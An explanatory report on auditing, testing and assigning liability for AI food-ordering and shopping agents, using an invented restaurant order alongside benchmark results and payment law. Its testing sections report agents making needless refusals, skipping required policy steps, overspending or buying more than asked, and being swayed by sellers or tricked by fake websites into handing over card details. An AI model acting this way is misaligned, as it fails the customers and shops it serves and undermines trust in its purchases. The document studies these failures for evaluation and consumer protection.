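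Missing events are a more serious problem. As Srivastava acknowledges, the design cannot detect an event that a company withholds before publication. An operator could therefore leave out the model's faulty payload and still have a timeline that passes verification. When the component that captures events fails, it lets purchases continue, which leaves a gap in the record at the moment something has gone wrong. The list of event types also ends with payment and fraud assessment, so the timeline would not show what the kitchen did.

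Within a batch, the software sorts a transaction's events by their recorded times, so their order can depend on the participants' clocks, although Srivastava writes that it does not. If an approval and a payment fall in the same batch, one slow clock could make the payment appear to come first.

The cost estimate also seems wrong. Srivastava puts the fee for publishing a root on the main Ethereum blockchain at about $1.50, which comes to $2,160 a day at one root a minute. That is about 0.2% of sales for a business that sells $1 million a day, not the "less than 0.007%" in the paper. Cheaper networks built on Ethereum could bring the cost down to the paper's figure.

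A restaurant can get much of the benefit of a blockchain without using one. If the agent's operator sends the customer a hash of the whole record as soon as the order goes through, the operator cannot later change the record unnoticed. The operator could still leave something out, as could a company using Srivastava's timeline.

### Completeness and privacy

A more complete record reveals more about the customer. The Lotus Kitchen record includes a home address, an evening when someone was there and a probable peanut allergy, though an investigator checking the number of avocado bowls needs none of these details.

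AP2 uses a signed document format that allows selective disclosure. The signer replaces a field with a single hash computed from its value and a random number. The holder can later reveal the value and the number to one party, who recomputes the hash and confirms that the signature covers that value. The other fields stay hidden.

A short menu allows few possible dinners, so without the random number, anyone could hash them all and look for a match. The protocol also protects the checkout hash that payment companies receive, by banning signature methods that always produce the same signature for the same content, so that nobody can prepare a list of hashes in advance. Srivastava's formula for event details requires no random value, so someone with the event record might be able to guess the dinner. Srivastava leaves to future work a method of proving facts about an event without revealing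 its data.

Selective disclosure works well for separate fields but badly for a conversation. The customer mentioned a peanut allergy and avocado in the same sentence, and that sentence is the best evidence of what they wanted. An operator could black out the allergy for the avocado dispute, but somebody would have to judge which words are relevant. If the complaint were about peanuts, the restaurant would have to see the mention of the allergy because it would be the main evidence.

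AP2 does not specify how long to keep the documents. Deleting everything when the food arrives would protect the customer's privacy but leave nothing to investigate, while keeping every conversation for years would create a store of addresses and medical details that someone could steal. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record until the deadline for disputing the payment, then delete the conversation, the address and the allergy information. The operator can keep the receipts and hashes for longer.

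A hash can show that a surviving copy of a record is genuine, but it cannot restore deleted text. The operator should therefore give the customer a copy of the request, the approved order and the receipts at the time of purchase. The customer already knows everything in that copy and has the strongest reason to keep it.

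## Testing ordering agents before and during use

To settle a complaint about a dinner with too much avocado, Lotus Kitchen would audit that order, whose records can show which component failed. Those records can't show how often the agent makes this mistake, so to decide whether it should keep taking orders, the restaurant has to audit the agent itself. That means measuring how often it errs, and in what ways, over many orders, including those nobody complained about.

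### What to measure

Suppose the restaurant sends an agent 100 test requests. The agent should fill 80 and refuse or query the other 20, for instance because a dish has sold out. It gets 70 of the 80 right, orders the wrong thing for five and refuses five. Of the other 20, it correctly refuses or queries 17 and places an order for three. It also skips the restaurant's required allergy question in 19 conversations. When the restaurant runs every request eight times, only 64 requests succeed all eight times.

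| Measure | What it counts | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Requests that end in the right order, or in a refusal or question where that is right | 87 of 100 requests |
| Policy adherence | Conversations in which the agent takes every step the shop requires | 81 of 100 conversations |
| Repeated success | Requests that succeed in every one of several runs | 64 of 100 requests, over eight runs |
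| Wrong purchases | Orders that differ from the request or that the shop should have refused | 8 of 78 orders placed |
| Needless refusals | Requests the shop could have filled but the agent declined | 5 of 80 requests |

Testers should publish wrong purchases and needless refusals together, because an agent that refused every request would make no wrong purchases but would also place no valid orders. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In Li's OrderBench, the agent placed three orders it should have refused, which is 3% of all requests but 15% of the 20 risky ones.

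An agent can pass a test of task success without following its policies. For example, an agent that should ask about allergies but never does can still order the right dinner for a customer who has none.

### Eight dinners in a row

A model's output varies from run to run, so the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Friday. If an agent gets each order right with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets eight orders right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A customer who orders once a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrong order in eight weeks. To have a 95% chance of getting all eight right, the agent would need to get each order right with a probability of about 0.994.

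Errors are often not independent, however. A second agent might also score 95% but always fail on requests for an option in only one of two bowls and always succeed on everything else. Of the customers who each repeat one order eight times, 95% would get eight correct dinners and 5% would get eight wrong ones. Testing each request once cannot distinguish this agent from one whose errors are random. The difference matters because a developer can easily reproduce and fix a consistent fault, but may need many runs to see a random one even once.

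### Visa's test of 22 models

A test that Visa published on 5 November 2026 gave 22 models from 12 laboratories three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a laptop or a personal care appliance. The customers left out important facts. In one task, the customer mentioned a relative's favourite TV brand and a membership with a supplier, but the model had to ask about the budget, video formats and gaming features. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing.

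The models failed 42.8% of runs. NDTV Profit rounded this to 43%, while Pravda.ru's *Visa Report* gave 42%, presumably by dropping the decimal. NDTV Profit also wrote that agents purchased unsuitable products in more than half of the failed runs, whereas Pravda.ru wrote that they recommended them.

According to Visa, 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. These were decisions to buy rather than completed transactions, because the test does not yet cover checkout, payment or order placement. Some of the products may also have been suitable, since the 54% includes runs in which the model chose a product without first uncovering every requirement and could have been right by luck. Visa's announcement does not separate these runs from the plainly wrong choices.

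All three attempts passed in 34.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of passing, that would have happened in 18.7% of cases (0.572³). The actual figure is higher at least partly because some models were stronger and some tasks were probably easier, so passes were concentrated in certain combinations of model and task. Even so, about 40% of all passes (1 − 34.2/57.2) came from tasks that the same model failed at least once, so a single demonstration of an agent buying the right TV is weak evidence about its next attempt.

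The best models passed 82.2% of runs and the worst 28.9%. Each model had only 45 runs, so the best score represents 37 passes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91% even if the runs were independent. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. This gap is partly due to the scoring, since a model had to uncover every requirement to pass.

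A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives slightly different results for the same first round. The pass rate was 56.6%, all three attempts passed in 33% of cases, and 53% of failures ended in a purchase. The report does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

Visa gains commercially when agents buy more and when people believe that agents need its controls. In June it announced a deal that lets people link their Visa cards to ChatGPT, but neither company disclosed the financial terms (Los Angeles Times, *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, 2026). Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, wrote in September that model capability was not the problem and that AI could already navigate digital commerce "quite well".

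The benchmark results two months later fit poorly with that view, so Visa probably did not design the test to make agents look good. But the announcement presents Visa's own products for agent purchases as a way to address the lack of trust, and a secure card token does not help an agent find out which video formats a customer needs. The announcement also does not name the 22 models, so readers cannot tell which are current. The failure rate is a poor guide to dinner orders because the Lotus Kitchen customer states the budget, the allergy and the avocado in the first message.

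### Following the shop's rules

A test that checks only the final purchase cannot measure whether an agent followed policy. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, January 2026) presents JourneyBench, a benchmark that measures this in 703 test conversations covering customer support for an online shop, a telecoms company and a lender. The researchers work at Observe.AI, whose agents handle calls for client contact centres.

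The benchmark represents each business procedure as a graph of steps, with conditions that determine which step comes next. A language model drafted ten of these graphs, and five contact centre workers reviewed each one. All five were satisfied with four of the graphs, and the benchmark uses three of those. Some conversations go smoothly. In others, the customer withholds a detail the agent needs, or one of the agent's tools returns an error, and the agent must not continue with steps that depend on the missing result.

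The score for a conversation depends on the agent's tool calls:

```
score = correct values / expected values,  if the calls match

the procedure exactly
score = 0,                                 otherwise
```

If Lotus Kitchen required an agent to read the menu, check the allergens, calculate the total and then place the order, an agent that placed the order before checking the allergens would score zero, even if the meal was good. An agent that harmlessly read the menu twice would also score zero. An agent that made the right calls with nine of ten values correct would score 0.9.

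The researchers compared two designs. In one, the model received the entire procedure in its prompt. In the other, ordinary software tracked the procedure and gave the model only the instructions and tools for the current step. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Entire procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
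| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

When software controlled the steps, GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o did with the long prompt. GPT-4o itself improved only in the difficult conversations. It scored 0.87 either way when everything went smoothly, but software control raised its score from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer withheld a detail. Agents with the long prompt often carried on despite the failed tool or missing detail. A restaurant that tests only with cooperative customers and working tools would miss this weakness.

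The four models in the published results all date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the two designs than about today's agents, although Observe.AI uses the design that performed better in its own products.

### Simulated customers

Paying people to hold thousands of test conversations is expensive, so testers often have a language model play the customer. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o played this role, using a goal, some facts such as an applicant's ID number, and instructions to talk naturally. Balaji and colleagues read low-scoring conversations and found that the simulated customer had caused some of the failures. It sometimes supplied details it had not been given or ended the conversation before the agent could finish.

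Either fault can produce a wrong score. Suppose the simulated Lotus Kitchen customer has no phone number to give, because the test checks whether the agent will stop and wait for one. If the simulator invents a number, the agent reasonably goes ahead with the order, and the test marks it as wrong. A fault can also help the agent, for example if the simulator repeats "only one with avocado" just before the order goes through. Reviewers who read only the low-scoring conversations will tend to miss faults that help the agent.

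*Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (Karthikeyan, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulator for restaurant orders, built at the restaurant software company Toast. Karthikeyan argues that a single model has too much to do at once when it must remember the order, stay in character and write the replies, so the simulator divides this work among three agents. One records which dishes the restaurant's system has confirmed, another chooses the guest's mood and ordering style, and the third writes the guest's messages. Twenty invented guests, some decisive and some easily confused, each had three target orders of increasing complexity, making 60 test cases.

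Karthikeyan reports that this design beat a single model on every measure. However, 20% of the overall score is for decisions a reader can trace through the simulator's tool use, so a single model without tools automatically gets zero on that part. GPT-4o also played both the guest and the restaurant, and a model may understand its own phrasing more easily than a person's.

The stopping rule is a more practical problem, because the conversation ends when the confirmed order contains everything on the guest's list, even if it also contains something else. A simulated guest who wants two bowls could therefore finish with two bowls and a pudding without objecting. A separate score penalises the extra dish, but the simulation would not show whether the agent corrects the order when a guest objects.

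Code can catch the most obvious faults by comparing each fact the simulator mentions with the facts it received. A person should also read a random sample of the conversations, including the successful ones.

### Agentic Commerce World

Testers can avoid some of these faults by replacing the simulated person with fixed rules. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) does this in a simulated market where the tested model plays either a buyer or a merchant and every other participant follows a set policy. Code does the scoring instead of another model. The benchmark has one set of 200 tasks covering many parts of a purchase, and another of 60 tasks that involve searching a catalogue of 785,022 products.

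Ten models were tested on both sets. Their average scores across buyer and merchant tasks combined ranged from 65.9% to 85.6% on the first set and from 56.1% to 91.4% on the second. The table shows results for the buyer tasks, which are closest to the work of an ordering agent.

| Model | 116 varied buyer tasks | 45 buyer tasks with the large catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 86.2% |
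| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.3% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 80.0% |

A model's rank depends heavily on the test. Mistral Medium 3.5 ranks eighth in one column and fourth in the other, so a shop choosing a model needs to test models on tasks that resemble its own orders.

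These averages include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of tasks done entirely right. On the first set, the ten models averaged about 77%, but only 1,139 of the 2,000 runs, or 57%, earned full credit. In one task, a buyer wanted the highest-quality product under $140 with at least a year's warranty. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one for $91 with a quality score of 82, although another cost $108 and scored 96. The purchase went through, and the model got 0.714 of a point for handling the rest of the task correctly, even though the customer would have had the wrong product.

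The researchers also traced where the other 861 runs lost most of their credit:

- 314 lost it over evidence, such as a missing or wrong source for a claim
- 208 over execution, such as an action the model left out
- 159 over choice, as in the $91 purchase
- 122 over authority, meaning that the market's rules rejected the action or it was unsafe
- 58 over two or more of these equally

On tasks with several items, every failure came from choosing the wrong items. In another case, a model bought a cheaper product with good reviews instead of the one that passed a required safety check. The model had permission to buy, so the purchase went through, but it scored zero.

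In 99 of the 861 runs, the market ended in exactly the same state as after a fully correct run of the same task. Lotus Kitchen could have this problem with an agent that never opens the ingredient list but happens to choose a bowl without peanuts. Its order is identical to that of an agent that checked, so only a record of the steps reveals that it skipped the check and might choose a bowl with peanuts for the next customer.

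Each model attempted each task once, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can succeed repeatedly. The catalogue is also fixed, so items never sell out because real customers bought them first. The ten models do not include Claude Opus 5, which came first in another test, by Alibaba.com. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*, it finished 61.7% of 107 merchant tasks, ahead of 12 other models. Those tasks involved import costs, return disputes and complicated shipping routes, so they reveal little about how well it would order a meal.

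### When there are many shops to choose from

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests how agents choose between sellers. *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes* (Nawrocki, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 virtual customers and 300 virtual businesses, in which agents ordered food or hired people for home improvements. Each customer had a list of required items and amenities. The agents did better than simple rules such as always taking the cheapest offer, and GPT-5 came close to the best possible result.

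In Microsoft's tests, AI shopping agents compared fewer businesses when they had more search results, because they tended to accept the first offer that was good enough. Most contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the exceptions, while GPT-4o and GPTOSS-20b were especially likely to take the first offer, according to Coinlive's *Microsoft Shows AI Shopping Agents Still Struggle With Basic Decisions*. Sellers could also sway the agents with marketing tactics that work on people. Microsoft concluded that agents should assist human decisions, not replace them.

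The models named in these accounts all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more thoroughly. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the weakness persists. In their large catalogue, the ten models averaged 94% for producing valid actions, but only 76% for searching and 74% for deciding.

Test conditions can change such figures greatly. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* describes a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University in which eight models chose between packets of coffee. Given a vaguely worded goal, the models found the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions when looking up product details was free, but in only 29% when each lookup carried a simulated cost of $10. With a precise goal, the rate fell only from 94% to 83%. The $10 charge is unrealistic, but an operator that limits lookups to save money might see a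 similar effect. Tests should therefore run under the same limits as the live agent.

Simulations also leave out the banks and websites that a real order depends on. Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse a real credit card, with price caps of $80 for toys and $150 for running shoes and kitchen appliances. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the agents placed 22 orders for a total of $1,845.64. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, which Dentsu had to clear by hand, and one retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests. Twenty-two orders are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if all of them had been correct, a true error rate of up to about 13% would be compatible with the result.

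### Sampling live orders

Once the agent is taking real orders, someone has to keep checking them, because the menu, the model and the customers all change. The simplest method is to have a person review a random sample, comparing each customer's messages with the payload and the menu as it stood at the time. If Lotus Kitchen reviews 200 of a month's 2,000 orders and finds six wrong, its best estimate of the error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

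A random sample is a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. If one order in 1,000 contains an allergen that the customer ruled out, a random sample of 200 orders has only an 18% chance of including one. The restaurant should therefore review every order that mentions an allergy and randomly sample the rest. It must keep the two groups separate when it calculates the overall error rate, because allergy orders are not typical.

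A sample should also include conversations that ended without an order, or the restaurant will never see its needless refusals.

A language model can review far more conversations than a person. Observe.AI's clients use one for quality checks, according to Balaji and colleagues. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was clear and polite and whether it resolved the request. These questions suit support calls better than orders, because a polite agent can still order a dish with peanuts for someone who is allergic to them. The reviewing model therefore also needs questions about exact items, options and allergies. People should check a random sample of its verdicts, including orders it passed, because it may misread an instruction such as "only one with avocado" in the same way as the ordering model.

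### Replaying past failures

Each confirmed error can become a permanent test. Lotus Kitchen would save the customer's messages, the menu from that evening and the correct result, then run the case again whenever somebody changes the model, its instructions, the validator or the menu. The replay must use a test version of the backend so that it doesn't send the kitchen a real order.

After a model change, running the test case with the old menu gives a fair comparison because only the model differs. After a menu change, the case has to run with the new menu, and a person may need to update the correct result. For example, if the restaurant starts to offer pineapple, an agent that still refuses it is making an error.

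One replay per case is not enough for a fault that appears at random. If the agent still makes the mistake in 20% of runs, a single replay passes 80% of the time, and the developer may believe the fault is gone. Ten replays would all pass only about 11% of the time.

A collection of past failures also needs plenty of ordinary orders. If most of the cases are orders that the agent should have refused, a new model that refuses nearly everything will pass them. The restaurant should also keep some cases hidden from developers, who may otherwise adjust the agent until it passes the cases they can see without improving on similar ones. Fan and colleagues plan to keep part of their next benchmark unpublished for the same reason.

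### Corrections and refunds

The agent's mistakes can also come to light when customers press "change it", cancel, complain or ask for a refund. Corrections before payment reveal mistakes that customers caught on the approval screen, and refunds reveal some of the mistakes they missed there. The restaurant should record a reason for each, because a customer may simply have changed their mind about tofu when the agent made no error. It should also count every correction by a worker, including workers at an outside company, whom Presto left out of its "non-intervention" rate.

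Trends in these numbers are easy to misread. If corrections fall from eight to four per 100 orders after a model update, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or customers may have stopped reading the screen. The random sample can help distinguish the two. If reviewers find fewer payloads that were wrong before the approval step, the model has improved. If they find just as many, customers are missing more of them and more mistakes are reaching the kitchen.

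Refunds undercount an ordering agent's errors because some customers eat the wrong meal without complaining. The number of refunds also depends on the restaurant's policy, because making refunds harder to get would lower the number even if the agent made as many errors as before.

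## Who pays for a wrong order

Lotus Kitchen may refund a wrong dinner just to keep a customer. If it refuses, the customer bears the loss unless a rule makes someone else pay. Which rules are available depends on what went wrong.

### Three kinds of claim

A payment is unauthorised if whoever made it had no authority to use the customer's money. An authorised payment can still be for the wrong thing, for example because the agent misread the request. The shop can also send the wrong item after the agent places the right order.

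| Claim | At Lotus Kitchen | What the customer wants back | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | A thief copies the card number and orders dinner for £34.00 | £34.00 | The bank or card issuer |
| Authorised payment for the wrong thing | The agent orders avocado in both bowls, for £34.00 instead of £32.50 | £1.50 for the extra avocado, or £14.50 if nobody will eat that bowl | The agent's operator |
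| Goods not as described | The order lists one avocado bowl, and the kitchen sends two | A new bowl, or its price of £13.00 | The restaurant |

Payment law has long had remedies for theft and for shops that send the wrong goods, so a customer has good reason to describe an agent's mistake as one of those. An order over the customer's limit is the hardest to classify. If the delivery fee takes a dinner over the limit, to £40.50, the customer has authorised the agent to pay for a dinner but not to spend that much.

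### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

The US Regulation E covers electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. It defines a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it (eCFR). The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or PIN, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make payments.

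Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets someone else, such as a relative or colleague, make payments is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission given. If Lotus Kitchen were American, a customer who lent a friend a debit card to buy dinner for under $40 would be liable for the full amount if the friend spent $400.

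A customer who gives their card to an agent is probably in the same position. The customer could argue that the rule does not cover software, because it refers to a "person" and both examples are people. But if the agent is not a person, it looks like a tool the customer used, and a payment the customer initiated is not unauthorised either. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the customer gave that company the card.

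Lawyers and banks appear to read the rule this way too. The Goodwin commentary, which Mondaq republished, calls the position between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, as saying that once customers authorise an AI to act, banks hold them responsible. Neither source cites a case about an AI agent, so these are interpretations of a rule written for people.

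The customer has a better claim if a criminal is involved, because the commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when someone obtained the card from the consumer through fraud or robbery. A fake website that tricks an agent into entering the card number comes close to this, although the criminal got the number from the agent, not the consumer. The customer can also end their liability for later payments by notifying the bank. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not be enough, because the rule requires the customer to notify the bank.

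### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z covers credit cards. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use that brings the cardholder no benefit, by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Actual authority is what the cardholder granted. Implied authority covers what naturally goes with that grant, such as paying the delivery charge on a dinner. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. State law determines whether any of these exists. The question arose before AI agents, and in FindLaw's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, the main issue on appeal was what creates apparent authority.

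Under US Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if a thief orders online with only the details printed on the card. But an agent that goes beyond its instructions may well have apparent authority, in which case its order would not count as unauthorised use. The regulation's official commentary makes the cardholder liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

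Credit card customers also have a claim that does not depend on who had authority. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* includes among billing errors a charge for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This covers the wrong food, the wrong quantity, a late delivery and a delivery to the wrong address, but not a complaint about the quality of food that the customer accepted.

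The customer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but does not have to complain to the restaurant first. While the issuer investigates, the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days.

If the order lists one avocado bowl and the kitchen sends two, the customer has a straightforward billing error. If the agent ordered two by mistake, the kitchen delivered what was ordered. The customer would then have to argue that "as agreed" refers to what they told the agent, which is difficult if the agent had authority to agree on their behalf. Goodwin thinks this rule still gives consumers more room to dispute a charge than Regulation E does, and warns merchants that some customers will report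 a purchase they regret as a failed delivery. When such a claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

Cardholders can also hold the card issuer responsible for most claims they have against a shop, but this right is of little use for a dinner order. The purchase must exceed $50 and must normally take place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the customer must first try to settle with the shop. The right also excludes tort claims, which include most personal injury claims. A customer hospitalized by an allergic reaction to peanuts could not use it to recover the hospital bill, even if the restaurant was clearly at fault.

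| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief ordered online with a stolen card number | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, and the customer owes nothing |
| The agent ordered two avocado bowls | The customer probably bears the loss | The customer probably bears the loss, but can try to claim a billing error |
| The kitchen added the second avocado | A claim against the restaurant | A billing error |
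| The agent ordered again after the customer told the bank or issuer to stop it | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), a compliance article for credit unions, points out that both regulations have procedures for correcting errors, but only Regulation Z lets customers recover money spent on goods that never arrived. The debit card entry in the third row follows from this difference.

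The customer may also have a claim against the agent's operator, though the law is least certain here. Goodwin expects courts to apply general contract and agency principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A large shop can use its contracts to pass losses on to the operator, but a small restaurant such as Lotus Kitchen probably lacks the bargaining power.

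### Britain: whose agent made the mistake

British consumer law is clearer when the shop runs the agent. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

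Lotus Kitchen cannot blame its ordering agent, or the company that built it, for a wrong order, just as it could not blame a waiter who wrote down two avocado bowls when the customer had asked for one. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law it interprets is.

The guidance doesn't make the restaurant responsible for an agent that the customer brings, such as Meta's Muse. But the company behind that agent also deals with consumers and has its own duties. In one of the CMA's examples, a service uses an agent to find deals for customers, and the CMA expects the results to match what the customer asked for. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) adds that an agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely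 to break the law. Neither document specifies who must pay for the avocado if an agent simply misreads "only one of the two bowls".

### Consent to pay in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general rule that customers must press a button for every payment, although some descriptions give that impression. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes says that fully autonomous agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. Payment Expert (2026) also reports that initiating a payment requires explicit consent.

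The original text of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* is more flexible. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Payments for a weekly dinner could be such a series. The payer can consent in advance, in whatever form they have agreed with their payment provider, and the two can agree on spending limits.

The greater obstacle is proving who is paying. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* explains that the rules on "strong customer authentication" require two of something the customer knows, something they possess and something they are. An agent cannot supply a fingerprint, and the existing exemptions offer limited alternatives.

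Under regulation 76, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The provider then has to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 replaces some of these rules.

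British law may therefore treat the £40.50 dinner differently. If the customer and their bank have agreed that the agent may make a series of payments, each under £40, a payment of £40.50 is not part of that series. The customer then has a good argument that it was unauthorised and that the bank must refund it. Under the American commentary, the customer is liable when someone they have given the card to uses it in a way the customer did not allow. The British argument is much weaker if the customer stated the limit only in a chat with the agent, because the bank never agreed to it.

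A separate rule may help when the agent's operator is a regulated business that initiates payments directly from bank accounts. The operator must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment from what the customer told it.

None of this helps a customer charged for an unwanted second avocado bowl. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could assess authorisation by asking separately whether the customer gave the agent a budget and whether each payment stayed within it. The £34.00 order for two bowls passes both tests. Section 75, which gives credit card customers extra protection when a purchase goes wrong, is also unlikely to help because it covers only items costing between £100 and £30,000. Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether Section 75 or chargeback (in which the card company takes a payment back from the shop) would apply to purchases within an AI platform.

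The British government has asked whether the rules need to change. Its consultation on payment regulation, which covered purchases by agents, closed on 6 October 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that requiring a person to oversee every action an agent takes is probably unrealistic.

The *Explanatory Note* to the British regulations states that they transpose part of the EU's revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Customers in EU countries therefore start from similar rules on consent and unauthorised payments, and probably face the same uncertainty about an agent with a budget. EU consumer law also makes sellers liable for goods that do not match the contract. That covers a kitchen's mistake, but it does not settle who is responsible for a mistake by the customer's own agent.

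### What companies promise

Companies can fill some of these gaps with their own terms, and have done so in opposite directions. In *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, Thubron quotes terms that the American retailer Target updated on 22 March. If a customer authorises Google's Gemini agent to act for them, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Target does not guarantee that the agent will do what the customer intends, and makes customers responsible for reviewing the agent's actions. A spokesperson said Target's standard returns policy still applies.

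American Express says it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reports. The protection covers purchases through specified agents, whose identity American Express verifies. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider to offer such cover. NDTV Profit reports that the payment company Stripe protects certain purchases through its Link wallet, while the electronics retailer Best Buy holds the customer responsible for an agent's activity.

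| Company | Its role | Who bears the cost of an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Shop | The customer, who can return the goods under the normal policy |
| Best Buy | Shop | The customer |
| American Express | Card issuer | American Express, for eligible customers and specified agents |
| Stripe | Wallet provider | Stripe's protection covers certain purchases |

Target's returns policy makes these terms less harsh than they sound, but under the same terms at Lotus Kitchen, the customer would have to keep and pay for the unwanted avocado. In Britain, Target's terms could also be disputed over whose agent Gemini is. They describe it as acting for the customer, but the CMA may regard an agent that a shop builds into its own service as the shop's.

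The value of the American Express promise depends on what counts as an error. Ordering two avocado bowls when the customer asked for one should surely count. It is unclear from the company's statement whether a poor choice, such as picking a mediocre restaurant, would count too.

### The banks' warnings

In September 2026 a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America called for stronger safeguards on shopping by agents. According to ConsumerAffairs, which cites Reuters, they warned that agents may ask for card details and type them straight into websites, buy more than the customer asked for, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Customers may also not know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong. The banks want shops and payment companies to know when a transaction involves an AI, and they want more openness about how agents make decisions.

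Banks have an interest in warning about payment methods, because they would rather not refund other companies' mistakes. JPMorgan Chase has gone further and restricted outside agents from operating on its customers' accounts, according to NDTV Profit. But the warning is well founded. If an American customer's agent pays Lotus Kitchen by debit card to save a small fee, the customer loses the right to claim a billing error when the kitchen sends the wrong food. The customer should choose the payment method, and the agent should not be able to change it.

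### Should the cheapest checker pay?

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the loss.

In this invented example, an agent misreads one order in 100 and each mistake wastes a £14.50 bowl, so the average loss is 14.5p per order. The operator could have a second model compare each order with the customer's message, which costs 1p and catches 80% of the mistakes, saving 11.6p. The customer could instead spend 20 seconds studying the approval screen. If their time is worth £12 an hour and they catch half of the mistakes, this costs 6.7p and saves about 7.3p. After costs, the operator's check saves 10.6p per order and the customer's saves about 0.6p. But if the customer bears the losses, the operator pays 1p for a check that saves it nothing directly,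 so it may not run the check.

By the same reasoning, other parties should pay for the mistakes they can most easily prevent. The restaurant can most easily keep its ingredient list up to date and read its own kitchen tickets, and the wallet can most easily enforce a spending limit. Only the customer can mention an allergy that nobody else knows about.

The approval screen is a serious problem for this argument. An operator can add a line such as "2 bowls, both with avocado", which takes the customer three seconds to read, or about 1p of their time. The operator can then claim that the customer can check the order as cheaply as its own software can, and so should pay for anything they approved. Operators could escape most losses this way without making their agents more accurate. The screen would also probably catch fewer mistakes than assumed in the argument, since the people in Yan's experiment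 approved many of the actions that went beyond their tasks.

One reply is to compare the effort per mistake caught rather than the effort per check. A glance takes little effort, but if it usually misses the mistake, many glances are needed for each one caught. An operator can also use one customer's complaint to fix the fault for thousands of others, whereas a careful customer protects only their own order.

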